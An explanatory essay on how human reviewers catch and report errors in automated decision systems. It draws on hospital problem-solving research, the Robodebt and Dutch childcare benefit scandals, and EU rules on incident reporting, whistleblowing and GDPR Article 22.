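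Counting an AI's outputs can also fail to reveal errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest monitoring tools that track changes in how common a condition appears to be and in the make-up of patient groups. If the share of heart sounds labelled abnormal suddenly doubled, for example, someone should investigate. But in their experiment, five of the ten sounds in each of the four blocks were abnormal, and the AI labelled six, seven, six and five as abnormal. The count was right only in the block where every recommendation was wrong.

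Recording a person's judgement before they see the output would have given a much clearer signal. If physicians were right about 80% of the time on their own, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, their first answers would have agreed with it on 74% of sounds in the first block and only 20% in the last. Judging first did not help the physicians resist bad advice, but comparing the records of many physicians could still help someone notice that the system has changed.

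### When confidence scores and explanations help

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch proposed showing radiologists the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reaches its outputs. The EDPS also recommends such cues, as do Schlicker and colleagues, but none of these proposals comes with a test of whether it would have prevented the mistakes.

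A confidence score helps if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the system marks 100 of 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these include 15 of the 20 errors. Checking those 100 would take 20 hours and could catch 75% of the errors, whereas the reviewer in the first example spent about 12 hours and caught 60%.

The other five errors carry high confidence, and reviewers may now check them even less. Defects are especially likely to produce high-confidence errors. A system that reads every date in the wrong order has no basis for lowering its confidence in any of them, and one that never receives a record can't account for its absence unless someone has programmed it to. The EDPS warns that systems often cannot judge the limits of their own competence, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if it has no mechanism for handing the case to a person. It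 suggests that a benefits system alert someone when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. Because this check compares two sources, it can expose bad data that a confidence score based on one source would not reveal.

Explanations are useful for much the same reason when they give the reviewer a fact to compare with something else. The child protection tool in Allegheny County could have done this by displaying its inputs, but a list of the factors that generally matter most would not have revealed the fault.

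In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that what people learned beforehand and the layout of the information also affected how well they detected errors in AI-extracted data. More information takes longer to read. The breast screening readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no AI marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. A tool that marked every faintly suspicious area would miss fewer cancers but leave readers less time for the areas it had not marked.

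## What reviewers do after they find an error

A benefits officer notices that the software has counted one wage twice for a woman with two part-time jobs, so her payment is too low. The officer can let the payment go out, override it, enter false data to make the software produce the right figure, ask a colleague, report the fault, or refuse to process more cases like it. The table shows what each response achieves if the officer does nothing else.

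| What the officer does | For the woman | For the system |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it pass | She gets too little money | Nothing changes |
| Overrides the output | She gets the right amount | Nothing changes, but the log shows an override |
| Uses a workaround | She gets the right amount, at least for now | Nothing changes, and the log looks normal |
| Asks a colleague | She waits, and the result depends on the answer | Nothing changes unless one of them passes it on |
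| Reports the fault | She still gets too little money | Someone may repair it |
| Refuses to continue | She waits | Managers may have to act |

An officer who finds an error sees only how much it costs one person, not how many people it affects. If the software takes fifty pence a week from 20,000 people, they lose about £520,000 a year between them, yet letting a fifty-pence error pass can seem reasonable to an officer with a long queue.

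Refusing to continue is the most drastic response, but it may achieve little, because a manager can give the file to somebody else unless the officer has authority to halt the system. Refusal works better when many officers refuse together or when nobody else can do the work, as with the maintenance workers in Crozier's tobacco factories.

A report that leads to a repair in three months protects later claimants, but this woman needs her money now. The officer should correct her payment and report the fault, which is sometimes a legal duty. Research in hospitals suggests that people under pressure usually fix the immediate problem without reporting the fault.

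### Fixing the problem or removing its cause

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, distinguish two responses to problems at work. In first-order problem solving, a worker gets whatever is needed to finish the task and leaves the cause alone. In second-order problem solving, the worker also does something about the cause, such as telling the department responsible or suggesting a change.

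One night nurse in their study ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit's supply so that her colleagues would have some too. Her patients got clean beds, but nobody learned why the linen had run out, and the other unit may have run short.

More unusually, an oncology nurse told a manager about another nurse's mistake. A new nurse from intensive care had brought her a sleeping two-year-old and left the child on a specialised bed that intensive care needed back. When the intensive care manager phoned to ask for the bed, the oncology nurse could have just returned it, but she also called the manager to explain what had happened, so that the new nurse wouldn't do it again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone into trouble.

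Tucker and Edmondson watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed 12 nurses afterwards. They recorded 194 failures, 28 of which were tasks done wrongly or needlessly. The other 166 were obstacles, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or incorrect information.

For 93% of the obstacles, nurses did only what the patient needed. Just 7% of their responses were second-order, even though the researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem. An earlier paper by Tucker and colleagues gives the same 7% figure. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, in the patient safety magazine PSQH, reports that the earlier paper found only one case in which anyone changed the system to make a problem less likely to recur.

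The nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten of those observed for a full shift stayed on afterwards without extra pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blame practices that hospitals value, rather than a lack of effort. Nurses took pride in solving problems by themselves, and hospitals kept staffing so tight that nurses had no time to do more. Managers had also stepped back from daily work to give nurses more independence, which left nurses to deal with problems that often began in other departments, where they had little influence.

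The quick fixes took 33 minutes of an average eight-hour shift. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that they cost a 200-bed hospital at least $256,000 a year in nursing time.

The researchers chose most of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so bad hospitals are unlikely to explain the low rate of second-order problem solving. But about a third of the observation took place at one small hospital, and the researchers could have missed a nurse who raised a problem days later.

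The 7% figure may not apply to reviewers of software. A nurse knows at once that linen is missing, whereas a reviewer first has to recognise that an output is wrong and then suspect that the error isn't a one-off. But a reviewer who overrides an output leaves a record with no extra effort, while the nurse who borrowed linen left none.

### How workarounds hide a defect

A workaround can remove even that record. Suppose the officer finds that the software calculates the woman's payment correctly if her two employers are entered as one. This is quicker than an override, which requires a written reason, and she gets the right amount. But her file now lists only one employer. If she later loses one of her jobs, she may appear to be unemployed.

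The false entry also spoils the evidence needed to find the defect. In the office of 50 reviewers described earlier, ten of the 20 people with two employers got wrong outputs each week. If reviewers catch six of those ten errors and override the outputs instead of making false entries, the log will contain about 300 overrides a year for people with two employers, and anyone looking for a pattern could find it.

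If the reviewers merge the employers instead, the log will contain none. The records will show only 14 people a week with two employers, and four of those will be errors that nobody has noticed. Managers see 2,000 completed cases a week and have no obvious reason to look further.

Skilled staff may hide a defect especially well. In an article about Tucker's research, the Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that the most experienced nurses were particularly good at solving problems quickly and returning to their patients, but rarely dealt with the underlying causes. Tucker said that the nurses devoted all their effort to the individual patient and that hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

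A rule that lets the officer use the workaround but requires a note that can be counted later would be better than a ban alone. Under a ban, the officer could not merge the employers, and if there were also no time to write an override, the woman would get too little money. The note helps only if it gives a specific reason, and the Danish caseworkers often recorded "other".

Tucker and Edmondson argue that when managers hear nothing about failures, it is more likely because they are not present or receptive enough than because there are no failures. Work may seem to go smoothly for a long time because staff keep making up for the faults. The effort gradually wears them out and makes them even less inclined to look for causes.

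### Why staff keep quiet

Someone deciding whether to report a defect has to weigh the trouble of reporting against the chance that it will do some good. Let *c* be the cost of reporting to the reviewer, *q* the chance that the report leads to a repair, and *b* the benefit of a repair as the reviewer sees it. Reporting is worthwhile to the reviewer when

*qb* > *c*

In the example, reviewers correct about 300 outputs a year because of the defect. At six minutes each, that takes 30 hours of the office's time, but only 36 minutes for each reviewer. If a report takes half an hour to write and has a one in ten chance of getting the defect repaired, the reviewer who writes it can expect to save less than four minutes over the next year, while the office can expect to save three hours. A repair would also help about 200 people a year whose wrong outputs nobody catches, but the reviewer doesn't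 know about them.

So even a reviewer with nothing to fear will make the report only if they care somewhat about other people. Fear raises *c* further. Seventy per cent of the nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson interviewed believed that their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions on their own, and speaking up could make a nurse look incompetent. For 42% of the problems, nurses turned to people they were close to rather than those best equipped to correct the problem. This protected their reputation and spared them an unpleasant conversation with a manager or doctor.

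The belief that speaking up changes nothing lowers *q*. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". A nurse who thinks this way may stay silent even when speaking up feels safe.

Staff who expect to lose their jobs for reporting faults will report few of them, even to a manager who repairs faults quickly. A promise not to punish anyone for reporting reduces that fear, but it won't bring in many reports if earlier ones went unanswered. Tucker and Edmondson recommend addressing both the fear and the lack of response. They also observed that nurses were more likely to tell managers about problems when the managers were present on the unit.

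With AI systems, reviewers may also be unsure whether there is anything to report. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned without prompting that the system was getting worse. But the experiment had no equivalent of a hospital's reporting system, so we can't tell how many would have filed a report at work.

Staff whose complaints go unanswered may stop relying on the system, as one of Snow's practitioners did because of its old data. This may have protected the families that practitioner dealt with, but the data stayed out of date for everyone else.

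### Robodebt

In Australia, a compliance officer reported a defect in the Robodebt scheme to the head of the department, but the report made little difference. The scheme raised debts against people who had received income support. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates it from July 2015 to November 2019.

Entitlement to income support depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual earnings. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

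A person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no work and claim benefits for the other half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 that fortnight. This person is entitled to the full $600 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. But the annual earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $200. Averaging therefore produces a debt of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total, although the person owes nothing.

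The average equals the true earnings of someone with the same wage all year. The defect therefore mainly affected people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year.

Before Robodebt, DHS already compared tax data with reported income, and compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year by hand. Under Robodebt, according to The Canberra Times, recipients had to prove that a debt was wrong, which was often impossible.

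Officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, saw the problem before the scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says one of them drafted an email saying existing policy and legislation did not support the proposal. Later edits softened this wording.

The Mandarin reports that Colleen Taylor, a frontline DHS compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk in early 2016 because she was concerned that averaging would create false debts. A supervisor or help desk can usually explain how to apply a rule but not change it. In February 2017, Taylor emailed the department's secretary, its most senior official. According to The Canberra Times, she had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and her warnings went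 unheeded. She retired in mid-2017.

Taylor's warning reached someone at the top of the department with authority over the system, but went no further. DHS could have compared a hundred averaged debts with payslips and counted how many were wrong. It continued to raise debts by averaging for more than two and a half years.

The secretary didn't have to rely on one officer's word. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which investigated six people referred to it by a royal commission, reports that in early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the scheme and DHS had engaged the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems. In 2018 a later secretary raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief counsel.

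Legal advice was also slow to reach the people who needed it. Lawyers Weekly reports that the royal commission found that if DSS had disclosed advice it received from a law firm in August 2018, DHS should have gone to the Solicitor-General sooner. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone gave the government no proper legal basis for demanding a debt. DHS then took six weeks to share this advice with DSS.

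By then the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to The New Daily (2024), which also links it to several suicides. The government agreed to pay $1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. It also reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

A taskforce later investigated whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. It found 12 breaches by Kathryn Campbell, a former head of DHS, including failures to seek legal advice and to respond adequately to whistleblower complaints. SBS reports that the taskforce also found a culture in which staff felt unable to raise risks. Taylor's emails show that speaking up was possible, but what happened to her warnings could reasonably have led other staff to conclude that there was little point in doing so.

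The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programs, and a process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback. It also recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. The feedback process addresses *q* directly, because it requires managers to respond.

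### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, many reviewers had too little information to give a warning. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of inaccuracy. When the system flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand. Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that these civil servants got no information about why the score was high.

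The system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. A reviewer could ask a parent for receipts and find a mistake in them, but could not see whether nationality had helped raise the score. Only someone who could see how the model worked or compare many flagged cases could have warned about this defect.

Reviewers might also have struggled to spot legal mistakes. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), an investigation for the Dutch finance ministry, reports that most jobs in the benefits directorate required only a basic vocational qualification. With rare exceptions, the teams handling cases had no advanced legal expertise, and the law gave them little discretion.

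The affair's best-known internal warning concerned a process that did not depend on the risk model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to investigate intermediaries suspected of organising fraud. One of its cases, CAF-11, began with reports from the municipal health service about a childminding agency. The benefits directorate stopped payments to parents who used the agency and examined their entitlement by hand. Officials stopped the payments on information that justified only further inquiry, as HMRC did years later with travel data.

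Sandra Palmen joined the directorate in 2016 as its coordinator for legal and technical quality. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, ruled against the directorate in a CAF-11 parent's case. Two days later, Palmen wrote a memo for the management team.

In the memo, which PwC (2021) reproduces in its appendices, Palmen said she thought the case against the childminding agency was strong, partly because applications listed childcare on impossible dates such as 30 February. But she wrote that the directorate had stopped benefits for about 300 people on the wrong legal basis and had left some objections unanswered for more than two years. She also asked how staff could have begun an investigation without work instructions.

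Palmen advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation through a settlement. She also urged the managers to rethink the directorate's procedures, which had harmed the parents.

At first, managers handled the memo quickly. Palmen sent it to a member of the management team on 13 March. Another member called it a good overview, predicted that the matter would become very serious and suggested telling the director as soon as possible. This manager also wanted to change Palmen's statement that she would have advised against the directorate's appeal to the Council of State, so that it said only that a different choice could or should have been made.

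The next day, the managers discussed the memo at an away day with no fixed agenda. They set up one working group to seek a solution with the parents' lawyer and began improving the procedures. The lawyer wanted a single settlement sum for all the parents they represented, while the directorate insisted on seeing evidence from parents before paying compensation. The talks broke down in June. The group working on procedures finished its new process charts a year later.

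The directorate did not follow Palmen's advice to compensate the parents, as the chair of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, said. The managers did act on the memo to some extent, however. Their argument against the settlement she proposed was that parents who signed it would lose the right to appeal. This was a fair concern, although it did not help parents still waiting for money.

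Palmen's warning went no further than the management team. The director did not discuss the memo with the director-general of the tax authority and told PwC that he or she had wanted to wait for the National Ombudsman's findings on the same case. PwC found no sign that anyone sent the memo outside the directorate before June 2019. Palmen had left in May 2017, partly because she disagreed with the managers about where her role belonged in the organisation.

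The director also told PwC that the Council of State's ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation mattered more than the memo and dealt with similar issues. The Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, so senior officials could have learned much of what Palmen knew without seeing her memo. The memo also did not identify everything that was wrong. In 2019 another official reviewed the file and concluded that the original investigation of the agency was too poorly documented to justify what the directorate had done to the parents.

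PwC's account has some gaps. One member of the 2017 management team refused an interview, and nobody took minutes at the working group's meetings with Palmen's colleagues. Nobody had sent the memo to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the team's archive. It was even harder to find because it had no date, addressee or signature.

In June 2019 the responsible junior minister asked whether anyone had raised doubts about CAF-11 earlier, and Palmen sent the memo again. Officials mentioned it in a draft factsheet but dropped that factsheet from the final set. PwC found no clear explanation for this, though people it interviewed thought it was probably because the memo had never reached the top officials.

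The same thing happened in August 2020, when Palmen sent the memo to an official collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry. The official did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for information that had reached the deputy director-general or above. Members of parliament then found the memo mentioned in the old draft factsheet and asked for it by name. They received a redacted copy in October 2020 and the full text in December.

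## Who must report a defective system, and to whom

Sandra Palmen coordinated legal quality at the Dutch benefits directorate, so warning managers about unlawful procedures was part of her job. A reviewer who checks outputs one at a time may have no instruction to do so. The EU's rules on reporting faulty AI systems place the duty on organisations.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A company that sells its own CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. A benefits agency that builds and uses its own system is both.

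Before anyone repairs a defect, the reviewer usually has to tell the deployer, and the deployer has to tell the provider, which then has to investigate. Deployers and providers may also have to inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. The deployer and provider duties in the table come from that Act and apply only to high-risk systems. Most of these duties have no practical effect yet.

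| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a problem | Depends on the contract, profession or safety law | Usually the employer | Depends on the same rules |
| Deployer reports a risk | Reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay |
| Deployer reports a serious incident | The deployer identifies one | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
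| Provider reports a serious incident | A likely link between the system and the harm | The authority | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 in some other cases |
| Provider investigates and repairs | It has reported a serious incident | Cooperates with the authority | Without delay |

The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives employees who report a breach of the Act the same legal protection whether they work for a provider or a deployer.

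### What deployers and providers must do

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Software that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits is also high-risk.

Under Article 26, deployers must monitor such systems. If they have reason to think that using one as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must report this and stop using the system, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

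A serious incident requires harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

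The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the part about fundamental rights narrowly, so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action. Only large-scale, significant interference with those rights would count, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity.

It is much less clear whether the guidance would cover the benefits software that counts one of a claimant's two wages twice. The test for serious harm to property is mostly about damaged objects, although it also mentions people's livelihoods. The error might amount to sex discrimination if most people with two part-time jobs are women. A reviewer who meets one such claimant every few weeks couldn't know that, and the agency would have to compare the figures for men and women.

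The duty to report applies even when a person's decision comes between the system's output and the harm. The Commission's examples of indirect harm include a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis of a scan and a lender who refuses a loan because of a wrong score. The draft excludes incidents that result from users' "unexpected errors". Given the evidence on automation bias, it would be hard to call a reviewer's approval of an obviously wrong output unexpected, though a provider could argue that it was.

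If a reviewer catches a wrong output before it harms anyone, there is no serious incident to report under Article 73. An agency could override the same error 300 times a year and never trigger that article. It might still have to report a risk under Article 26, because the overrides are good evidence that the system goes wrong in normal use.

The draft guidance would give deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's duty to report to the authority. Neither the Act nor the draft specifies when an organisation becomes aware of something that only one of its reviewers knows. An agency whose reviewers keep quiet could go months without officially identifying an incident.

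After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. A quick repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong, so the provider should save a copy first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

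Some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. One example is a company that builds a general-purpose model and sells its own CV-screening tool based on it.

Many of the systems described earlier would probably be exempt from all these duties because they don't count as AI under the Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Australia's income averaging, which caused enormous harm, was a rule of that kind, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably not be subject to the Act's reporting requirements.

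### What applies in December 2026

Article 26 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the relevant parts of the Act because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The rules for hiring and benefits systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

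Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the new regulation did not change its start date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as 2 August 2026. But the article probably has nothing to apply to yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

The Act's transitional rule also narrows the duty to report. For a high-risk system already on the market or in service when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. An employer that keeps using a hiring system from 2026 without significant design changes might therefore never have to comply. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefits agency could discover a defect in an older system in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to tell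 anyone.

*The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in July that the Commission had not published its final guidance on serious incidents. The 24-hour limit was therefore still a proposal. Several countries had also not appointed all the authorities that are supposed to receive the reports.

Article 87 of the AI Act, which protects people who report infringements of the Act, now applies. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover such reports before 2 August 2026.

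### What binds the reviewer

The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report but does not oblige them to do so. It covers employees, contractors and suppliers who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, even if they turn out to be wrong. An employer may not dismiss or demote them for reporting, and if it dismisses someone after a report, it must prove that it had another reason. People can report internally or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

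The protection applies to reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields. An employee who reports that software reads colleagues' emotions at work is reporting a breach of a ban that took effect in February 2025. Data protection is also one of these fields, so a reviewer who reports that a hiring system uses personal data unlawfully doesn't have to wait until 2027 to be protected. But a reviewer who reports that software underpays people with two jobs may not be reporting a breach of EU law, and would then depend on national law for protection.

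The AI Office has its own whistleblower channel for people with a professional connection to the providers the Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The Office acknowledges reports within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim. Most reviewers in benefits agencies would need to report to a national authority instead. Anyone who suspects an infringement can also complain to the relevant authority under Article 85. The AI Office's form for such complaints requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

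Any legal duty on the individual reviewer has to come from elsewhere. An employment contract, job description or professional code may require staff to report faults. For example, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to raise concerns when inadequate equipment or systems put patients at risk. German civil servants must object to orders they consider unlawful. Safety law goes furthest in placing duties on individual workers.

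### Safety at work, medical devices and aviation

The EU's 1989 workplace safety directive requires national laws to make workers immediately tell their employer, or colleagues responsible for safety, about any situation they reasonably think poses a serious and immediate danger to safety and health. Workers must also report shortcomings in protective arrangements. The duty extends only as far as a worker's training and instructions allow, and it does not reduce the employer's responsibility. The directive is a model for hiring and benefits systems but doesn't directly cover them, because a wrongly rejected job application is not a danger of this kind.

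The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days for manufacturers' reports, although the 2-day limit is for serious threats to public health. It requires governments to encourage reports from doctors and patients but does not itself oblige doctors to report. Some countries have stricter rules. In Germany, for example, people who use medical devices professionally must report suspected serious incidents. When an AI system is a medical device, injuries are reported under the Regulation, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

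Three features of the medical rules would be especially useful for automated decisions. A serious incident includes one that *might have led* to serious harm, so it still counts if a doctor corrects the error at the last minute. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. An agency with similar rules would count overrides as near misses and investigate when overrides became more common among people with two employers. The medical definition of an incident also includes mistakes people make because of a device's ergonomic features, which would cover confusing displays like the one in the Polish job centres.

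In aviation, a 2014 EU regulation places the duty directly on individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and certain others have 72 hours to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. It must also keep staff informed about what it learns from reports and how it acts on them.

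An airline may not punish employees for what they report, even if the report reveals their own honest mistake. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Whistleblower law mainly protects people who expose a breach, usually someone else's. A benefits officer who reports a defect may have to admit having approved wrong outputs for weeks, so the aviation rule would help them more than whistleblower law would.

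Aviation relies on people noticing individual events, which is harder to copy in hiring. Pilots know when an engine fails, and they share the danger with their passengers. A recruiter who rejects good candidates because of faulty software loses little and may never hear of them again. A duty to report known problems will therefore miss most of the harm in hiring unless auditors also sample rejected applications.

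### The moral argument for reporting

A reviewer may have a moral duty to report a defect even if no law requires it. The argument has four premises.

1. The reviewer knows, or has good reason to believe, that the system is seriously harming people.
2. The reviewer can pass this knowledge on at a reasonable cost.
3. Someone who receives it can act on it.
4. A person who can help prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost ought to do so.

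If all four are true, the reviewer ought to report the defect.

A reviewer often can't be sure that the system is defective, because two wrong outputs may be a coincidence. How much evidence they need depends on whom they tell. The philosopher Richard De George argued that an employee is obliged to go public only if they have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that disclosure would work. A reasonable suspicion should be enough to tell a manager about two odd cases, because doing so accuses nobody and a mistaken report can be put right much faster than a mistaken public disclosure.

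If every suspicion is worth reporting, managers may fear getting too many weak reports. In the office of 50 reviewers described earlier, each reviewer handles about four people who have two employers over ten weeks, and half of the outputs for those people are wrong. Suppose each reviewer's other cases also fall into groups of about four, such as people who have just moved house, and reviewers report whenever they catch two wrong outputs in the same group.

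At the error and detection rates used earlier, about 17 reviewers would then report a possible defect affecting people with two employers. Coincidence would produce about three other reports, probably each about a different group. Someone who sorted the 20 reports by group would know where to look first. Real reviewers don't track their cases this carefully, so the office would get fewer reports of both kinds. But reports too weak to prove anything separately can be strong evidence together. Regulators have less time for each office, so they can reasonably set a higher threshold for reports.

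The second premise is easy to satisfy if reporting is safe. In the same office, a repair would help about 200 people a year whose wrong outputs nobody catches. Even if a report had only a one in ten chance of leading to that repair, half an hour's work would spare about 20 people a year on average.

When reviewers risk reprisal, a duty to report can demand too much. We can't expect a temporary worker with children to risk losing a job for a modest chance that the system will be fixed, and legal protection may come only after months in court. The reviewer might still have a duty to do something less risky, such as reporting anonymously or talking to a union representative. The managers who made reporting dangerous would bear more of the blame if the defect went unreported.

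The third premise fails if the reviewer tells only people who cannot change the system, as happened with Colleen Taylor's first warnings about Robodebt. A reviewer should first tell someone who can change the system or who has to pass the report on. If nobody answers and serious harm continues, there is a case for reporting to someone more senior or to a regulator, although each step is usually harder on the reviewer.

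The duty to report a defect can also rest on a narrower principle than the fourth premise, which some people reject because it seems to demand too much of bystanders, who could spend their whole lives preventing harm. The philosopher Michael Davis argued that whistleblowers are typically obliged to speak because they would otherwise be complicit in wrongdoing. A reviewer who knows that half the outputs for some group are wrong, and keeps approving them unchecked, takes part in the harm. I find this more convincing than treating the reviewer as a bystander, at least for people who approve outputs before they take effect.

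An employer could also use the duty to shift blame onto its reviewers, by putting "report all defects" in every contract and then blaming the reviewers when a defect comes to light late. The argument supports a duty to report what one knows or reasonably suspects, which is far narrower than a duty to notice everything. For example, it would be unfair to blame participants in the heart-sound experiment for failing to report a decline they had not noticed.

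A dated report can also make it harder to shift blame onto the reviewer, because it proves what managers knew and when. The duty to report should therefore come with a duty on managers to reply. Under the workplace safety directive, workers' duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility, and this rule would apply to automated decisions with little change.

### What a useful report contains

A reviewer doesn't need to diagnose the fault. An initial report on the double-counted wage could be this short:

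> Since 2 March I have handled four claims from people with two employers. In two of them the software counted one wage twice, so the weekly payments were £41 and £56 too low. I checked both against payslips. The other two were correct. Both wrong cases involved an employer that pays monthly, but that may not be the cause. I overrode the two payments and left the employer records unchanged. I have attached the case numbers. Please check all claims with two employers, and tell me by Friday whether to keep approving them.

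The two correct cases matter because two errors in four cases suggest a different problem from two errors in 400. The reviewer explains how they know the outputs were wrong, and keeps their guess about monthly pay separate from what they saw. Because they left the employer records unchanged, an investigator can still find similar cases in the database. If the reviewer had used a workaround, the report should describe it so that someone can correct the records later. Asking for an answer by Friday makes it easier to tell whether anyone has dealt with the report.

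The person who receives the report can add technical details, such as the software version and the date of its last update, and should save the logs promptly. Once Article 26 applies, deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but they may delete them after that. If nobody notices a defect for eight months, the records of the first wrong outputs may already be gone.

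A recruiter who suspects that hiring software marks down career breaks should report how many CVs with and without breaks they compared, and how many of each the software rejected. If they saw only the shortlisted candidates, they should say so.

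## When the law treats human review as real

Two people apply for similar jobs at different companies, and the same software ranks both near the bottom. At the first company, the software sends the rejection automatically. At the second, a recruiter glances at the ranking and clicks "reject". EU data protection law may prohibit the first company from rejecting people this way. If the law allows it, the applicant can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. The second applicant has none of these rights if the recruiter's click counts as a human decision.

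An employer can therefore remove the safeguards easily by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. The researcher Ben Wagner warned in 2019 that rules for purely automated decisions don't apply when people rubber-stamp the result, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). A witness made the same point to Canadian MPs and said that the person may look at the output for only three to five seconds (testimony published by openparliament.ca). Courts and regulators have responded with tests of whether a person was really involved.

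### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

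European regulators hold that one click by an employee does not take a decision outside Article 22, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Their guidelines, on which the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) builds, require oversight that is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a profile to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

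The Dutch consultation draft adds that review may not count if the reviewer has no opportunity to consider anything beyond the software's data. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment, which the clock-in times alone would not have shown. The draft also warns that an organisation's interests can interfere with review, as when an intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of insurance customers too often.

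Sometimes one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. On that view, the applicant could not get a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

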